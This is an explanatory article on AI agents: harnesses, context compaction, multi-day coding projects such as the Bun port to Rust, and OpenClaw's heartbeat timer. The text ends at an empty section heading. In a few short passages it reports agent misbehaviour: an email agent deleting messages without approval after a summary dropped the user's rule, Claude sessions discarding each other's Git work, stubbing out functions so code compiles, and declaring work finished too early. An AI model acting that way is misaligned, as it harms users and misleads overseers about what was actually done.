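# Persistent Operation, Autonomy and General Intelligence in AI Systems

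## Capability, general intelligence, autonomy and persistent operation

An AI agent is a computer system that works towards a goal by taking actions, such as searching the web, editing files or sending messages, with some independence from the people who set the goal. Most recent agents are built around a large language model, a trained network that takes in text and produces more text. Ordinary software turns some of that text into actions. Agents of this kind can work for hours or days. Running for a long time, acting without supervision and being good at many things are different properties, and a system can have one without the others. An agent that works on a task for days does not necessarily have a will of its own or the ability to do any job.

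Four terms keep them apart:

- Capability is how well a system performs a given kind of task. It belongs to the task as much as to the system: a program can play superb chess and do nothing else.
- General intelligence is competence across a wide range of tasks, unfamiliar ones included. Researchers dispute where the threshold lies, and whether autonomy or memory belongs in the definition.
- Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without human involvement. It depends on what people permit and how they design the system, as well as on what the system is able to do.
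- Persistent operation is continuing to act over time, across sessions, without a person starting each one. A session is one continuous stretch of work.

A fifth term, apparent agency, covers the impression that a system has aims and pursues them, whatever produces the behaviour.

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed the research and found no standard definition of "agent". They contrast OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The first emphasizes independence from the user and the second control over the method. Neither definition specifies how long the system runs or how many kinds of task it can do. Lassiter and Bent list autonomy and "temporal coherence" as separate dimensions, and by the latter they mean consistency across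 memory, context and intent. This differs from persistent operation, because a program can run for a year and still be inconsistent.

### Three machines

A thermostat may run for years unattended, and nobody approves each switching of the boiler, so it has persistent operation and, within its narrow domain, autonomy. Franklin (1997), in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, described its entire environment as a single variable, the temperature, and its motivation as a single built-in drive to keep that variable within a range. The thermostat has only one capability, and running longer will not add another.

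A driverless taxi is far more capable, but it also operates only within limits. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was running its service in 14 American cities by September 2026. Its cars are at Level 4 on the usual scale of driving automation. According to Engadget's *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, this means the people inside are passengers, not backup drivers, provided the car stays within its intended conditions. Those conditions are called the operational design domain, which Californian rules define by geographic area, type of road, speed, weather and similar factors. Waymo (2026) states that its cars may operate at all hours of the day and night, and that it may change the operating parameters of some or all of them at various times. An older page from Let's Talk Autonomous Driving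 said that riders could not pick a destination outside the approved zone because the software would not produce a route that left it.

Two details about the taxi also apply to software. First, permission to operate is separate from capability. California's motor vehicle authority approved a larger area for Waymo in the north of the state on November 21, 2025, according to a Waymo map caption. Such an approval extends where a car may act alone, whether or not its driving has improved. Second, people still support a car with an empty driver's seat. An earlier Waymo application for driverless testing lists training programmes for fleet response specialists and rider support agents. The same document defines an automated driving system as one that can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis, whether or not it is limited to a particular domain, so a system can do the job unaided without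 being able to do it everywhere.

A plain chat model, meaning a language model with a text box and no means of acting, is the opposite case. It can answer questions about Roman law and then about a failed cake, but it does nothing until someone asks. It also doesn't store the conversation. Developers who use Anthropic's Claude models normally resend the full history with every message, as Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains. Developers can also write earlier replies in that history themselves, and Claude will continue from them even though it never produced them.

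OpenAI likewise describes each text request as "independent and stateless". Both companies offer to store the conversation for the developer, but the storage is outside the model. Anthropic does this in a trial feature whose threads expire five minutes after the last request, while OpenAI uses objects that can last across sessions and devices. When a developer chains one OpenAI response to the next, the company still bills all the earlier text as new input, as one would expect if the model has to process it again.

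| Machine | Range of tasks | Acts without a person? | Keeps going without a person starting it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | One: holding a temperature | Yes | Yes, for years |
| Driverless taxi | One: driving, inside an approved area | Yes, within limits the company sets | In part: the service runs day and night, but a rider orders each trip |
| Plain chat model | Almost any subject, in text | No | No |

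The thermostat and the chat model clearly show that breadth is distinct from autonomy and persistence. They are less useful for distinguishing autonomy from persistence, because the thermostat has both and the chat model has neither. Software agents show that distinction better, because a permission setting can control an agent's autonomy while a timer controls its persistence.

### The 1990s definition of an agent

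Computer scientists faced this problem in the 1990s, during an earlier wave of interest in software agents. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) asked how an agent differs from any other program. Existing definitions helped little. In their standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig called something an agent if one can regard it as sensing its surroundings and acting on them. Franklin and Graesser objected that every program meets this definition if input counts as sensing and output counts as acting.

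Their own definition of an autonomous agent has more conditions. The system must be within an environment and part of it. It must also sense its surroundings and keep acting on them for some time, following "its own agenda", and its actions must influence what it later senses. The last condition creates a loop in which the system's actions change the environment, and the system then senses the changed environment.

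The conditions exclude a payroll program. It takes input and produces output, but the output does not normally change what it will receive later. It also does not act over time, because it runs once and then "goes into a coma, waiting to be called again". Franklin and Graesser make the same point with a spell checker. It is typically not an agent when it is an add-on to a word processor, but it might well be one if it watches the typing and corrects words as they appear. The two forms could have identical capability and differ only in how they run.

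A thermostat meets every condition of Franklin and Graesser's definition of an autonomous agent, as they openly accept. They put it at the low end of the range, with one or two senses, a single action and an "absurdly simple control structure", and put humans and some animals at the high end. They meant the definition to capture only what all agents share, and to add further properties for narrower classes. Calling something an autonomous agent in their sense therefore doesn't imply that it is intelligent. Nor does the phrase "its own agenda" imply that the agent wants anything. Franklin held that designers build the drives in, and that a statement of the thermostat's drive describes a causal mechanism.

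Franklin and Graesser's table lists "autonomous" and "temporally continuous" as separate properties. An autonomous system "exercises control over its own actions", and a temporally continuous one "is a continuously running process". They require both of every agent, along with responsiveness to the environment and goal-directedness. This requirement caused few problems for the machines of their day, but it fits present ones less well. A coding agent edits a file, reads the result and edits again, so it passes both of the tests that the payroll program fails, but only until it finishes and becomes inactive, as that program does.

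They also used "autonomous" more loosely than the definition above. In their view, someone locked in a cell or riding in an elevator can't move about freely but "is still autonomous", which treats restrictions as part of the environment. For AI systems, it is more useful to count permissions as part of autonomy, because the people who deploy a system choose them. Changing one setting is often enough to let the same model do much more or much less unaided.

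### The parts of an AI agent

An agent of the current kind has six parts, if one counts the person.

The model produces text, including requests for action. Its context window is the limited amount of text it can take into account in one call. Engineers measure this window in tokens, the short fragments of words that a model processes. OpenAI counts input, output and any intermediate reasoning against the same limit.

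The harness is the software around the model. It calls the model in a loop, carries out the actions the model requests and determines what text the model receives next. Anthropic says of its programming product, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." When the conversation history grows too long for the context window, the harness replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary can omit information. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost.

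Tools are the functions the model can request, such as a file search, a web search or a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Without tools, Claude "can only respond with text", according to Anthropic.

External memory consists of files or databases outside the model, which the agent writes in one session and reads in a later one. Each Claude Code session begins with an empty conversation and carries over only what the harness loads from disk, such as the user's file of standing instructions and the first part (at most 200 lines or 25 kilobytes) of a file of notes that Claude has saved.

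Permissions determine which requests the harness will carry out and whether it needs approval first. In Claude Code's manual mode, a person approves each file edit and shell command. In its automatic mode, a second program called a classifier reviews most of these actions and blocks those it classifies as risky, without consulting anyone. An agent in automatic mode can therefore have a good deal of autonomy without persistent operation. For example, it may work unsupervised for twenty minutes, then stop until someone types again. Permissions matter most when a mistake can't be undone. Anthropic notes that Claude Code can reverse its own file edits but not changes to a remote database.

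The human sets the task, grants the permissions, can interrupt at any moment and receives the result. In many agents, only the human starts the loop.

### One small task, step by step

Suppose a shop owner asks a coding agent to change the closing time on the shop's contact page to 18:00. The agent has to find the file, edit it and report back. The sequence below follows the loop described in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*.

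1. The harness assembles a prompt, the text that the model will receive. It contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on permissions, any memory files and the name of the current folder. The owner's sentence comes last.
2. The model returns a request to search the folder for the words "closing time". Nothing has yet happened to any file. The request is only text in a set format.
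3. The harness checks the request against the permissions. A search changes nothing and the owner's settings allow it, so the harness runs the search tool and adds the result, a file name, to the end of the prompt.
4. The harness calls the model again with the longer prompt. The model returns a request to read the file, and the harness runs it and adds the contents. On the third call the model returns a request to replace 17:30 with 18:00.
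5. In manual mode the harness now pauses and shows the owner the proposed edit. If the owner agrees, the edit tool changes the file and the harness adds a confirmation to the prompt. If the owner refuses, the harness adds a rejection message instead, after which Claude, according to Anthropic, typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.
6. On the fourth call the model returns ordinary text with no tool request in it: the contact page now gives 18:00. The harness treats the missing request as the end of the job, shows the text to the owner and stops.

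The two companies count turns differently. Bolin counts the whole exchange, from the owner's sentence to the final message, as one turn. Anthropic counts each round trip, so the same exchange is four turns, three with tools and a last one with only text. Anyone comparing how many turns two agents took needs to know which count applies.

Each of the four calls started with only the text supplied to it. Bolin notes that Codex keeps every request stateless, so the total text it sends grows with the square of the conversation's length. If the first prompt has *p* tokens and each round adds *k* more, call number *n* carries *p* + (*n* − 1)*k* tokens, and the first *n* calls carry *np* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2 in total. For the shop's four calls, that is 4*p* + 6*k*. Codex reuses its earlier computation for the unchanged beginning of the prompt, so the computation needed to run the model grows roughly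 linearly. The continuity that the owner sees over those few minutes comes from a growing document, which the harness keeps and the model processes anew on each call.

To the owner, it may well look as though something searched for the page, checked it, politely asked permission and reported back. We can dispel that impression by asking which part produced the behaviour that looked like agency, and what would be lost without that part. We should ask the same questions in every case.

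In the shop, the owner initiated the task, and the model chose which file to edit and what to change. With a worse model, the loop would run just as smoothly but might change the wrong page. The harness kept the work going from one step to the next. Without it, the model would have returned one search request and nothing more would have happened. The system asked before making edits because of a permission setting. If the owner switched to a mode that accepts edits automatically, it would stop asking, even with the same model.

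Whether a behaviour comes from the model or from another part of the system varies by behaviour, so each one has to be examined separately. Any agent built on a model stops when the model is removed, so saying that the model caused a behaviour is always true but seldom informative. A better test keeps the model fixed and changes one other part, such as the memory, the timer or the permissions. Where nobody has run that test, researchers have to infer the answer from the system's design and logs, and it deserves less confidence.

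## Multi-day software projects: how work continues when the model remembers nothing

The shop owner's agent needed four calls to change a closing time, and its whole history fitted in the context window. A large software project produces far more text than a window can hold. Agents can still work on such projects for days, using models that keep nothing between calls, because the harness and the agent store the state of the work outside the model, as a summary, a set of files or a full log of events.

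When the window fills up, the harness has two main options. It can compact the history and continue the session, or it can reset by ending the session and starting another with an empty window and a handoff file. Anthropic describes compaction as letting the "same agent" continue and a reset as starting a "fresh agent".

### What a summary can lose

According to *Slipstream* (2026), the agent usually pauses during compaction while a language model writes the summary. Harnesses often compact the context long before the window is full, because models become less accurate as their input grows, even when it still contains all the relevant information. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that nothing the summary leaves out reaches the model again in that session.

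*KVMem* (2026) gives a short argument that some loss is unavoidable in principle. Two different histories can have the same lossy summary, and if a later question depends on something that differs between them, the summary isn't enough to answer it. Counting shows that such pairs must exist. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, there are *V*ᴺ possible histories of *N* tokens but fewer than *V*ᴹ⁺¹ summaries of at most *M* tokens. If *M* is smaller than *N*, there are more histories than summaries, so at least two histories must share one.

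A good summary might drop only trivia, so the counting argument doesn't show that anything important is lost. But the summarizer has to guess what will matter later, and *Beyond Compaction* (2026) adds that nobody can detect its errors from the summary alone. Suppose a user tells an email agent to tidy the inbox and to ask before deleting anything. If the summary keeps the task but drops the rule, the model receives the same text as if the user had never made the rule. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example in which such an agent deletes ten emails without approval after a compaction. In its tests on rules that real users had given to coding agents, at most 28.6% survived.

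*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) measured how many rules were lost over repeated compactions. On average, about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. No other method consistently beat the model's default summary of its own work, even when the harness also saved the full earlier text to a file. User instructions are especially vulnerable because they often exist only in the chat, whereas an agent can reopen a source file that the summary omitted.

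### The harness of November 2025

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compared the problem to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. The team asked Claude Opus 4.5, then a frontier coding model, to build a clone of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. Even with compaction, the model failed in two ways. It tried to build the whole application at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, it would start a new session, see that much of the application worked, and declare the job done.

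The harness built against these failures gives the first session a special job, which is to prepare the project for all the others. This initializing session creates four things:

- a feature list, with over 200 entries for the claude.ai clone, each with steps for checking it and each marked as failing at the start;
- a progress file, in which later sessions record what they have done;
- a startup script that gets the application running;
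- a first commit in Git, a version-history system that stores successive states of a project so that anyone can inspect or restore them.

Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by two Anthropic staff members, set out what every later session does:

1. It finds its working folder and reads the progress file.
2. It runs the startup script and a quick test to confirm that the application still works.
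3. It picks exactly one feature that the list marks as failing.
4. It writes the code and tries the feature out in a browser, which it operates through an automation tool.
5. If the feature works, it commits the code to Git and marks the feature as passing.
6. If any failing features remain, another session starts with an empty window.

Limiting each session to one feature keeps it from attempting the whole application. The feature list makes it harder for a session to stop too early, because it no longer has to judge completeness from how much seems to be there. Regular commits mean that an interrupted session should lose little more than the feature it was working on. The browser test is meant to catch features that look finished but don't work, such as a button that does nothing. According to VentureBeat, the testing tools helped the agent find bugs that weren't obvious from the code alone,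 but the demonstration covered only web applications.

According to the instructions for *autonomous coding*, a third-party package that follows the same pattern, each coding session on a list of 200 test cases takes an estimated 5 to 15 minutes. At one feature per session, the whole list would take roughly 17 to 50 hours. An agent that appears to work for two days may therefore be 200 separate sessions connected only by files.

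Anthropic has since put the pattern into its product documentation. Its *Memory tool* page gives the instruction that developers' agents receive with the tool. The instruction includes the words "ASSUME INTERRUPTION" and a warning that any progress not recorded in the memory folder may be lost.

### Managed Agents: a log that outlives the running parts

A handoff file works only if the model writes it before the session ends. A program or server can crash first, and a crash is much more likely over several days. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service designed so that any running part can fail without ending the work. *Claude for long-horizon tasks* (Martin, 2026) dates the service's release to April.

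In the first version, everything shared one container, an isolated environment on a server. If the container failed, the session disappeared with it. Engineers call such a server a "pet", meaning an individual they can't afford to lose, as opposed to interchangeable "cattle". The redesign turned the running parts into cattle by separating three things:

- The session is a log of everything that has happened. The system adds events to it but doesn't rewrite old ones.
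- The harness runs the loop around Claude, as in the shop example.
- The sandbox is the environment in which Claude runs code and edits files.

If a sandbox fails, the harness reports the failure to Claude as an ordinary tool error. If Claude tries again, the system can set up a new sandbox from a standard recipe. If the harness crashes, a new one starts with the session's identifier, fetches the log and resumes from the last event. It doesn't need the old harness's working memory, because the old harness wrote events to the log as it ran. Anthropic also moved passwords and access keys out of the sandbox's reach, so that code written by the model can't read them. Martin considers this more important for an agent that runs unattended for ten hours.

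The log also keeps the original events after compaction, so the harness can fetch any stretch of them even when the model's window contains only a summary. In an example based on Martin's talk, the summary records that the tests ran, and the log shows that one failed. But a stored detail helps only if something causes the system to retrieve it, and a summary that reads "tests ran" is unlikely to prompt the model to look further. This may also be why *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found no consistent benefit from saving the full text to a file, although a file on disk differs from Anthropic's log.

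### What "the same agent" refers to

Suppose a managed agent works for a week. Its harness crashes on Tuesday, its sandbox fails on Wednesday, and by Friday the harness has compacted the context several times. Every running part has been replaced, and the context contains little or none of the text from Monday. The service still treats this as one session because the log and its identifier are the same, so "the same agent" here means roughly "whatever is continuing this log".

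The model is a poor criterion for what counts as a single agent. Many unrelated customers use the same model at once, and nobody would call all their agents one agent. Even within one project, developers often use the same model for several agents with different jobs. For example, one agent writes code and another, with its own context window and instructions, looks for faults in it.

Copying the log creates a problem. Two harnesses could resume from separate copies and do different things, and both would have an equal claim to be the agent that worked on Monday. We have no settled way to describe such a case, because nobody can copy a person like this.

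It is usually better to name the relevant part of the agent. Its ability depends mostly on the model, while the log records what happened on Monday. Whether the agent will still follow a rule it received on Monday depends on whether the rule is in the current context or in a file that the harness loads. An agent can therefore keep the same log and still lack an instruction that guided it the day before.

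### Porting Bun in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger project. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate all of Bun, the program he created for running and packaging JavaScript software, from Zig to Rust. Zig requires programmers to manage memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and leaks in Bun. Rust's compiler rejects many of those mistakes.

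Sumner is an interested party. He discloses that he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. Willison (2026) provides some outside confirmation that the result is in use, having found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the Claude Code program, which runs on Bun.

| Measure | Sumner's figure |
|---|---|
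| Original code | 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments |
| Time from start to merge | 11 days |
| Workflows | About 50 |
| Claude sessions running at once, at peak | About 64 |
| Commits | 6,778 |
| Lines added by the merged version | 1,009,272 |
| Cost at Anthropic's public prices | About $165,000 |
| Known regressions (things that used to work and broke) | 19, all since fixed |

Each workflow looped over a list of tasks. For each task, one Claude session did the work, at least two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers received only the changed code, not the reasoning of the session that wrote it, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

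Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. A workflow then produced a table showing how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Later sessions worked from both documents. After a trial on three files, the workflows translated all 1,448, at a peak rate of about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet.

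The compiler supplied the next list of tasks, about 16,000 errors, which the workflow saved to a file and divided among 64 sessions. (The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* gives about 1,600, but Sumner's own account gives the larger number.) Failing tests supplied the list after that. Two days after the first full run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. At each stage, a new session could find out what remained without knowing anything about earlier sessions.

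Working this way involves a lot of rereading. Before the merge, the sessions used 5.9 billion tokens of new input, 72 billion tokens of input reused from earlier processing, and 690 million tokens of output. Reused text made up about 92% of the input, and the model took in roughly 113 tokens for every one it produced.

#### What the engineer and the tests contributed

Sumner decided to go ahead with the port, to cover everything at once, and to follow the Zig code closely instead of improving on it. For most of the 11 days he monitored the workflows and read their output. When something went wrong, he generally had Claude change the loop that produced the code rather than correcting the code by hand.

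Some of those interventions were essential. About two minutes into the full translation, sessions sharing a folder began to run Git commands that set aside or discarded one another's work. Sumner had the workflow forbid those commands and then split the sessions among four copies of the project. Later, when instructed to get everything to compile, Claude replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. This resembles the premature finishing that Anthropic had seen in 2025, since the code compiled but did not do its job. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

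Bun's existing test suite defined when the port was finished. The suite was written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so it could check the Zig and Rust versions in the same way. On one Linux system it ran 60,624 tests with 1,386,826 individual checks. Sumner states that the project skipped or deleted none of the tests, and he confirmed himself that they were running before he merged the code. Few software projects have such a thorough, machine-checkable specification, so the port is weak evidence about projects where people still have to work out what they want.

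The tests also missed some bugs. In one of the 19 regressions, a session had left a comment in the new code, correctly describing a value of 64 as a placeholder until a later phase of the port supplied the proper one, but no later session acted on it. As a result, the number of long filenames that Bun could store fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Nobody has tested that estimate, and he adds that his team would never have spent the year on it. The port shows that work can continue across a great many sessions for 11 days, but it is weaker evidence of autonomy, because one expert watched the system for most of that time and launched an average of four or five new workflows a day.

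### Is this only note-taking?

Some critics consider the engineering less impressive than its description. flyingpenguin's *Solving Anthropic Memory Gaps in Long-Running Agents* argues that, without the marketing, Anthropic's 2025 harness amounts to "structured note-taking". Osmani is more sympathetic in *Long-running Agents*, but says a developer can build a working version in an evening with a short script and one data file. He thinks most of what the large companies have added makes the pattern recoverable, secure and observable at scale.

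The critics are right that information passes from one session to the next as text, and that the model has no other memory of the earlier work. But the work also depends on the harness, which starts the next session, runs the tests and rejects any feature that fails them. Even flyingpenguin's article acknowledges that the initializing session does far more than leave a note.

How much notes help also depends on the model that writes and reads them. Martin compared Claude models that could save notes in a folder while playing *Pokémon*. An older model wrote weak tactical notes and made little progress, while a later one wrote more strategic notes and got further. In another *Pokémon* example, Claude saved a wrong note about its location and then fell through a trapdoor. It fell through again in all five runs that used the uncorrected notes. When a separate process checked the notes against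 records of earlier play and corrected them, Claude avoided the trapdoor. Martin calls the example anecdotal, but it does show that stored notes can preserve mistakes as well as progress.

Anthropic's own comparisons are better evidence that more than note-taking is involved. In one, an engineer asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a program for making retro video games, first with a single agent and then with a harness that had separate agents for planning, building and testing. The single agent's game didn't respond to the controls, while the harness produced one that the engineer could play, at over 20 times the cost. Each setup was run only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But because the model was the same in both, the comparison helps separate its contribution from that of the harness, as the ARC-AGI-3 results do for retained context.

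The other comparison kept the harness and changed the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too soon when it believed it was nearing the end of its context window. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reported this behaviour in September 2025 under the name "context anxiety". The name describes the model's behaviour and isn't evidence that it felt anxious. Anthropic found that compaction alone wasn't enough to fix the problem, so its harness cleared the window and started a new session. When Anthropic ran the same harness with Opus 4.5, the behaviour was gone and the resets had become "dead weight". In their talk, Prabaker and Wilson place the change one model later, at Opus 4.6, but both of Anthropic's written accounts give Opus 4.5.

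Notes don't fully explain how work continues, because a new model made part of the note-passing system unnecessary. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped dividing the work into one-feature stages, and the building agent worked coherently for over two hours on a music program. The model now did work that the harness had done in 2025, such as keeping the agent from stopping early and breaking the task into manageable pieces.

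The newer models still began every call with only the text supplied to them, and the harness still compacted long histories and passed files between agents. Independent checking remained useful, because the testing agent found that the music program's record button switched on and off without recording anything. A person still had to start each project, although a heartbeat, the timer used by assistants such as OpenClaw, can start a session instead.

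## OpenClaw: an assistant that starts itself on a timer

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people install on their own computer, often a small one they leave switched on. They write to it through ordinary messaging services, and it can read their email, search the web and run commands for them. Unlike the coding agents in the last section, which stopped when they finished their list of tasks, OpenClaw has no last task. It sometimes writes to users first, so they may find a message from it in the morning even if they haven't used it since the previous evening.

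### The gateway

The gateway is the part of OpenClaw that stays on. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes it as a long-lived process that holds the connections to every messaging service the user has linked, such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack or Signal. Each machine has one gateway, and the operating system can restart it if it fails. The gateway contains no language model, so it calls a model of the user's choice when a message arrives and then delivers the reply.

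According to OpenClaw's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)*, a scheduler also runs inside the gateway process, "not inside the model", and saves its jobs to disk so that a restart doesn't erase them. A job pairs a time with an instruction, for example to send a briefing at seven every morning. At that time the scheduler calls the model with the instruction as input.

Franklin and Graesser required an agent to be a continuously running process. In OpenClaw, the gateway meets that requirement but the model doesn't. The gateway can do little by itself except pass messages and keep time.

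### The heartbeat

The heartbeat is a timer that calls the model at regular intervals, by default every 30 minutes, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login. In the version that OpenClaw documented in April 2026, the gateway sent the same message each time. It told the model to read a file named HEARTBEAT.md if one existed, to follow it strictly, to leave old tasks from earlier chats alone, and to reply HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needed attention. The gateway sent this text as a user message, so the model replied as usual, although nobody had just written to it.

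HEARTBEAT.md is a short checklist. The sample in the documentation has three lines: scan the inboxes for anything urgent, check in lightly during the day if nothing else is pending, and write down what is missing when a task is blocked.

If the model replies HEARTBEAT_OK, the gateway discards the reply and hides the exchange from the chat history, so the user sees only the heartbeats that produced some other reply. Someone who receives two messages in a day, and doesn't see the 26 other checks, could easily mistake the messages for spontaneous thoughts. OpenClaw also shows the "typing" indicator while a heartbeat is running, on services that support it.

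Some heartbeats don't reach the model. The gateway skips the call outside the hours the user has set, when the checklist is blank, or when none of its timed tasks is due. If the system is busy, the gateway skips the heartbeat and tries again later.

Frequent heartbeats can use many tokens because a stateless model has to reread the conversation each time. OpenClaw estimates that a heartbeat uses about 100,000 tokens if it resends a long conversation and 2,000 to 5,000 if it starts a fresh session. At 48 heartbeats a day, that is 4.8 million tokens compared with 96,000 to 240,000.

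### The files that supply memory and personality

OpenClaw's memory consists of text files on the user's computer. The model remembers only what someone or something has saved there, and "there is no hidden state", according to OpenClaw's documentation of September 2026. The main files are:

- USER.md, which holds the user's preferences and current projects;
- MEMORY.md, which holds lasting facts and decisions;
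- a dated file for each day, with more detailed notes that the model can search later;
- AGENTS.md, which holds the operating rules;
- SOUL.md, which sets the assistant's voice and opinions.

The scheduler also runs a background job called "dreaming," which scores recent notes and moves those that qualify into MEMORY.md.

OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It tells the model to have opinions, to find things amusing or boring, to be resourceful before asking, and to "come back with answers, not questions". It also tells the model to check before taking any public or outbound action that nobody requested. Another version, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md*, instead tells the model to be careful with external actions such as emails and bold with internal ones such as reading and organizing.

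These lines can affect how often the assistant consults its user, even though OpenClaw's personality guide reserves SOUL.md for voice and style and recommends AGENTS.md for rules. They also partly explain why OpenClaw seems to have a character, since the model receives a page describing that character and writes accordingly. Bau Lab, a research group that has run several of these assistants, points out in its guide *OpenClaw AI Agents* that changing the assistant's behaviour takes only an edit to a text file, with no programming. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent can make such edits too, even to its own operating instructions.

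### One simulated day

Suppose a translator named Ines runs OpenClaw as it was designed in spring 2026. She has limited heartbeats to between 08:00 and 22:00 and chosen Telegram for messages. Her checklist has two lines: report anything urgent in the inbox, and check in once during the afternoon. She has also scheduled two jobs, one at 02:00 to look for new translation contracts and one at 07:00 to send a briefing. The durations below are illustrative, but the steps follow OpenClaw's documentation.

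| Time | What happens | Does the model run? |
|---|---|---|
| 00:00–02:00 | The gateway keeps its connections open and skips four heartbeats, which fall outside the permitted hours. | No |
| 02:00–02:12 | The scheduler starts the contract search. The model looks through several sites and saves a list to a file. | Yes, for 12 minutes |
| 02:12–07:00 | The gateway waits. | No |
| 07:00–07:01 | The scheduler starts the briefing. The model reads the calendar and the saved list, and the gateway sends Ines a summary. | Yes, for a minute |
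| 07:01–08:00 | The gateway waits. | No |
| 08:00–10:30 | Six heartbeats run. Each time the model finds nothing urgent and replies HEARTBEAT_OK. | For 20 seconds every half hour |
| 11:00 | At the next heartbeat, the model finds an email from a client who has moved a deadline to tomorrow. It returns an alert, which the gateway delivers. | Yes, for 20 seconds |
| 11:05–11:07 | Ines asks for a draft reply to the client. | Yes, for two minutes |
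| 11:30–14:30 | Seven heartbeats run without result. From 13:10 to 13:50 the model also compiles a glossary that Ines has requested, so the 13:30 heartbeat has to wait. | For 40 minutes on the glossary, and 20 seconds per heartbeat |
| 15:00 | The inbox is quiet, and the model uses this heartbeat to ask whether Ines needs anything. | Yes, for 20 seconds |
| 15:30–21:30 | Thirteen more heartbeats run without result. | For 20 seconds every half hour |
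| 22:00–24:00 | The gateway skips the remaining heartbeats. | No |

The model runs for about 64 minutes in total, less than 5% of the day, and more than half of that time goes to two requests Ines makes herself. Yet to her the assistant seems to have been there for all 24 hours, because it worked during the night, noticed a problem in the morning and checked on her in the afternoon.

### What the timer decides and what the model decides

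Ines received three messages without writing first. She had set up one of them, the briefing, herself. The other two, the alert and the afternoon message, each needed a heartbeat and a line in her checklist. If she switched off the heartbeat, neither would arrive, even with the same model. They also wouldn't arrive if her checklist were blank, because OpenClaw would then skip the call.

In the April version, the heartbeat still runs if the checklist file is deleted, and "the model decides what to do". This is where the default design gives the model the most room for initiative, though the timer still determines when it runs, and the standing message still includes an instruction not to revive old tasks.

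Within each call, the model decides whether a change such as a moved deadline is worth an interruption, which tools to use, and what to write. A weaker model on the same timer might send alerts about newsletters or overlook the client's email. How useful the assistant's initiative is depends heavily on the model, even though the timer starts each call.

The model can also affect later calls by editing the checklist or creating scheduled jobs. If Ines asks it to add a daily calendar check, it can add a line to the checklist that every later heartbeat will follow. A run may then carry out an instruction that the model wrote, days after the conversation that prompted it. The run still depends on a timer and a standing instruction, but to find out whose idea the action was, a person has to trace the instruction back to its origin.

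OpenClaw's developers changed these defaults during 2026. In April they called the purpose of the heartbeat prompt "intentionally broad". By October, OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* called it "intentionally narrow", and users had to opt into proactive behaviour so that a default installation would stay quiet. By late November the developers had retired the heartbeat as a separate mechanism. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains that existing heartbeats become ordinary scheduled jobs. A new installation gets one such job, named "Proactive check", which normally runs every 30 minutes. It appears in the same list as any reminders, and if the user deletes it, OpenClaw doesn't create it again.

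### Overnight work in early 2026

Early users gave very different accounts of leaving the assistant alone. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) quoted an enthusiastic one by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. He wrote of waking up to find that his agent, Skippy, had done "eight hours of work" while he slept. It had read a thousand pages, organized files, drafted three project plans, booked travel and researched a question from the night before. When the computer went offline for six hours, he felt as if his best friend had disappeared.

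The account is a testimonial without logs, so readers can't tell how long the model ran or how good the plans were. According to the account, he had asked the research question himself at eleven the previous evening. An agent with a good list of such requests could produce most of this overnight without choosing any of the work.

Bret Greenstein, an executive at the consulting firm West Monroe, described asking an agent to have his clothes collected for dry cleaning. It contacted the cleaner, arranged a time by email, watched a doorbell camera to confirm the collection and told him when it was done. Greenstein supplied the goal, and the agent worked out the steps and kept track of them while waiting for other people. He nevertheless compared such an agent to "a toddler that needs to be overseen". He thought it reasonable to let one scan messages or follow the news overnight, but was doubtful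 about letting it answer customers.

Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, cautioned Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on each step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the chance of getting all 20 steps right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. That estimate is too low for work that a machine can check, such as the Bun port, because a failed test gives the agent another chance. An agent managing an inbox has no test suite to catch its errors, and it can't unsend an email.

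Several people found that they worked longer hours because their agents kept running. Goldman cites the investor Nikunj Kothari, whose friend left a party early to get back to his agents. A system can run all night, technically unsupervised, while its owner stays half awake checking the logs.

### Summer Yue's inbox

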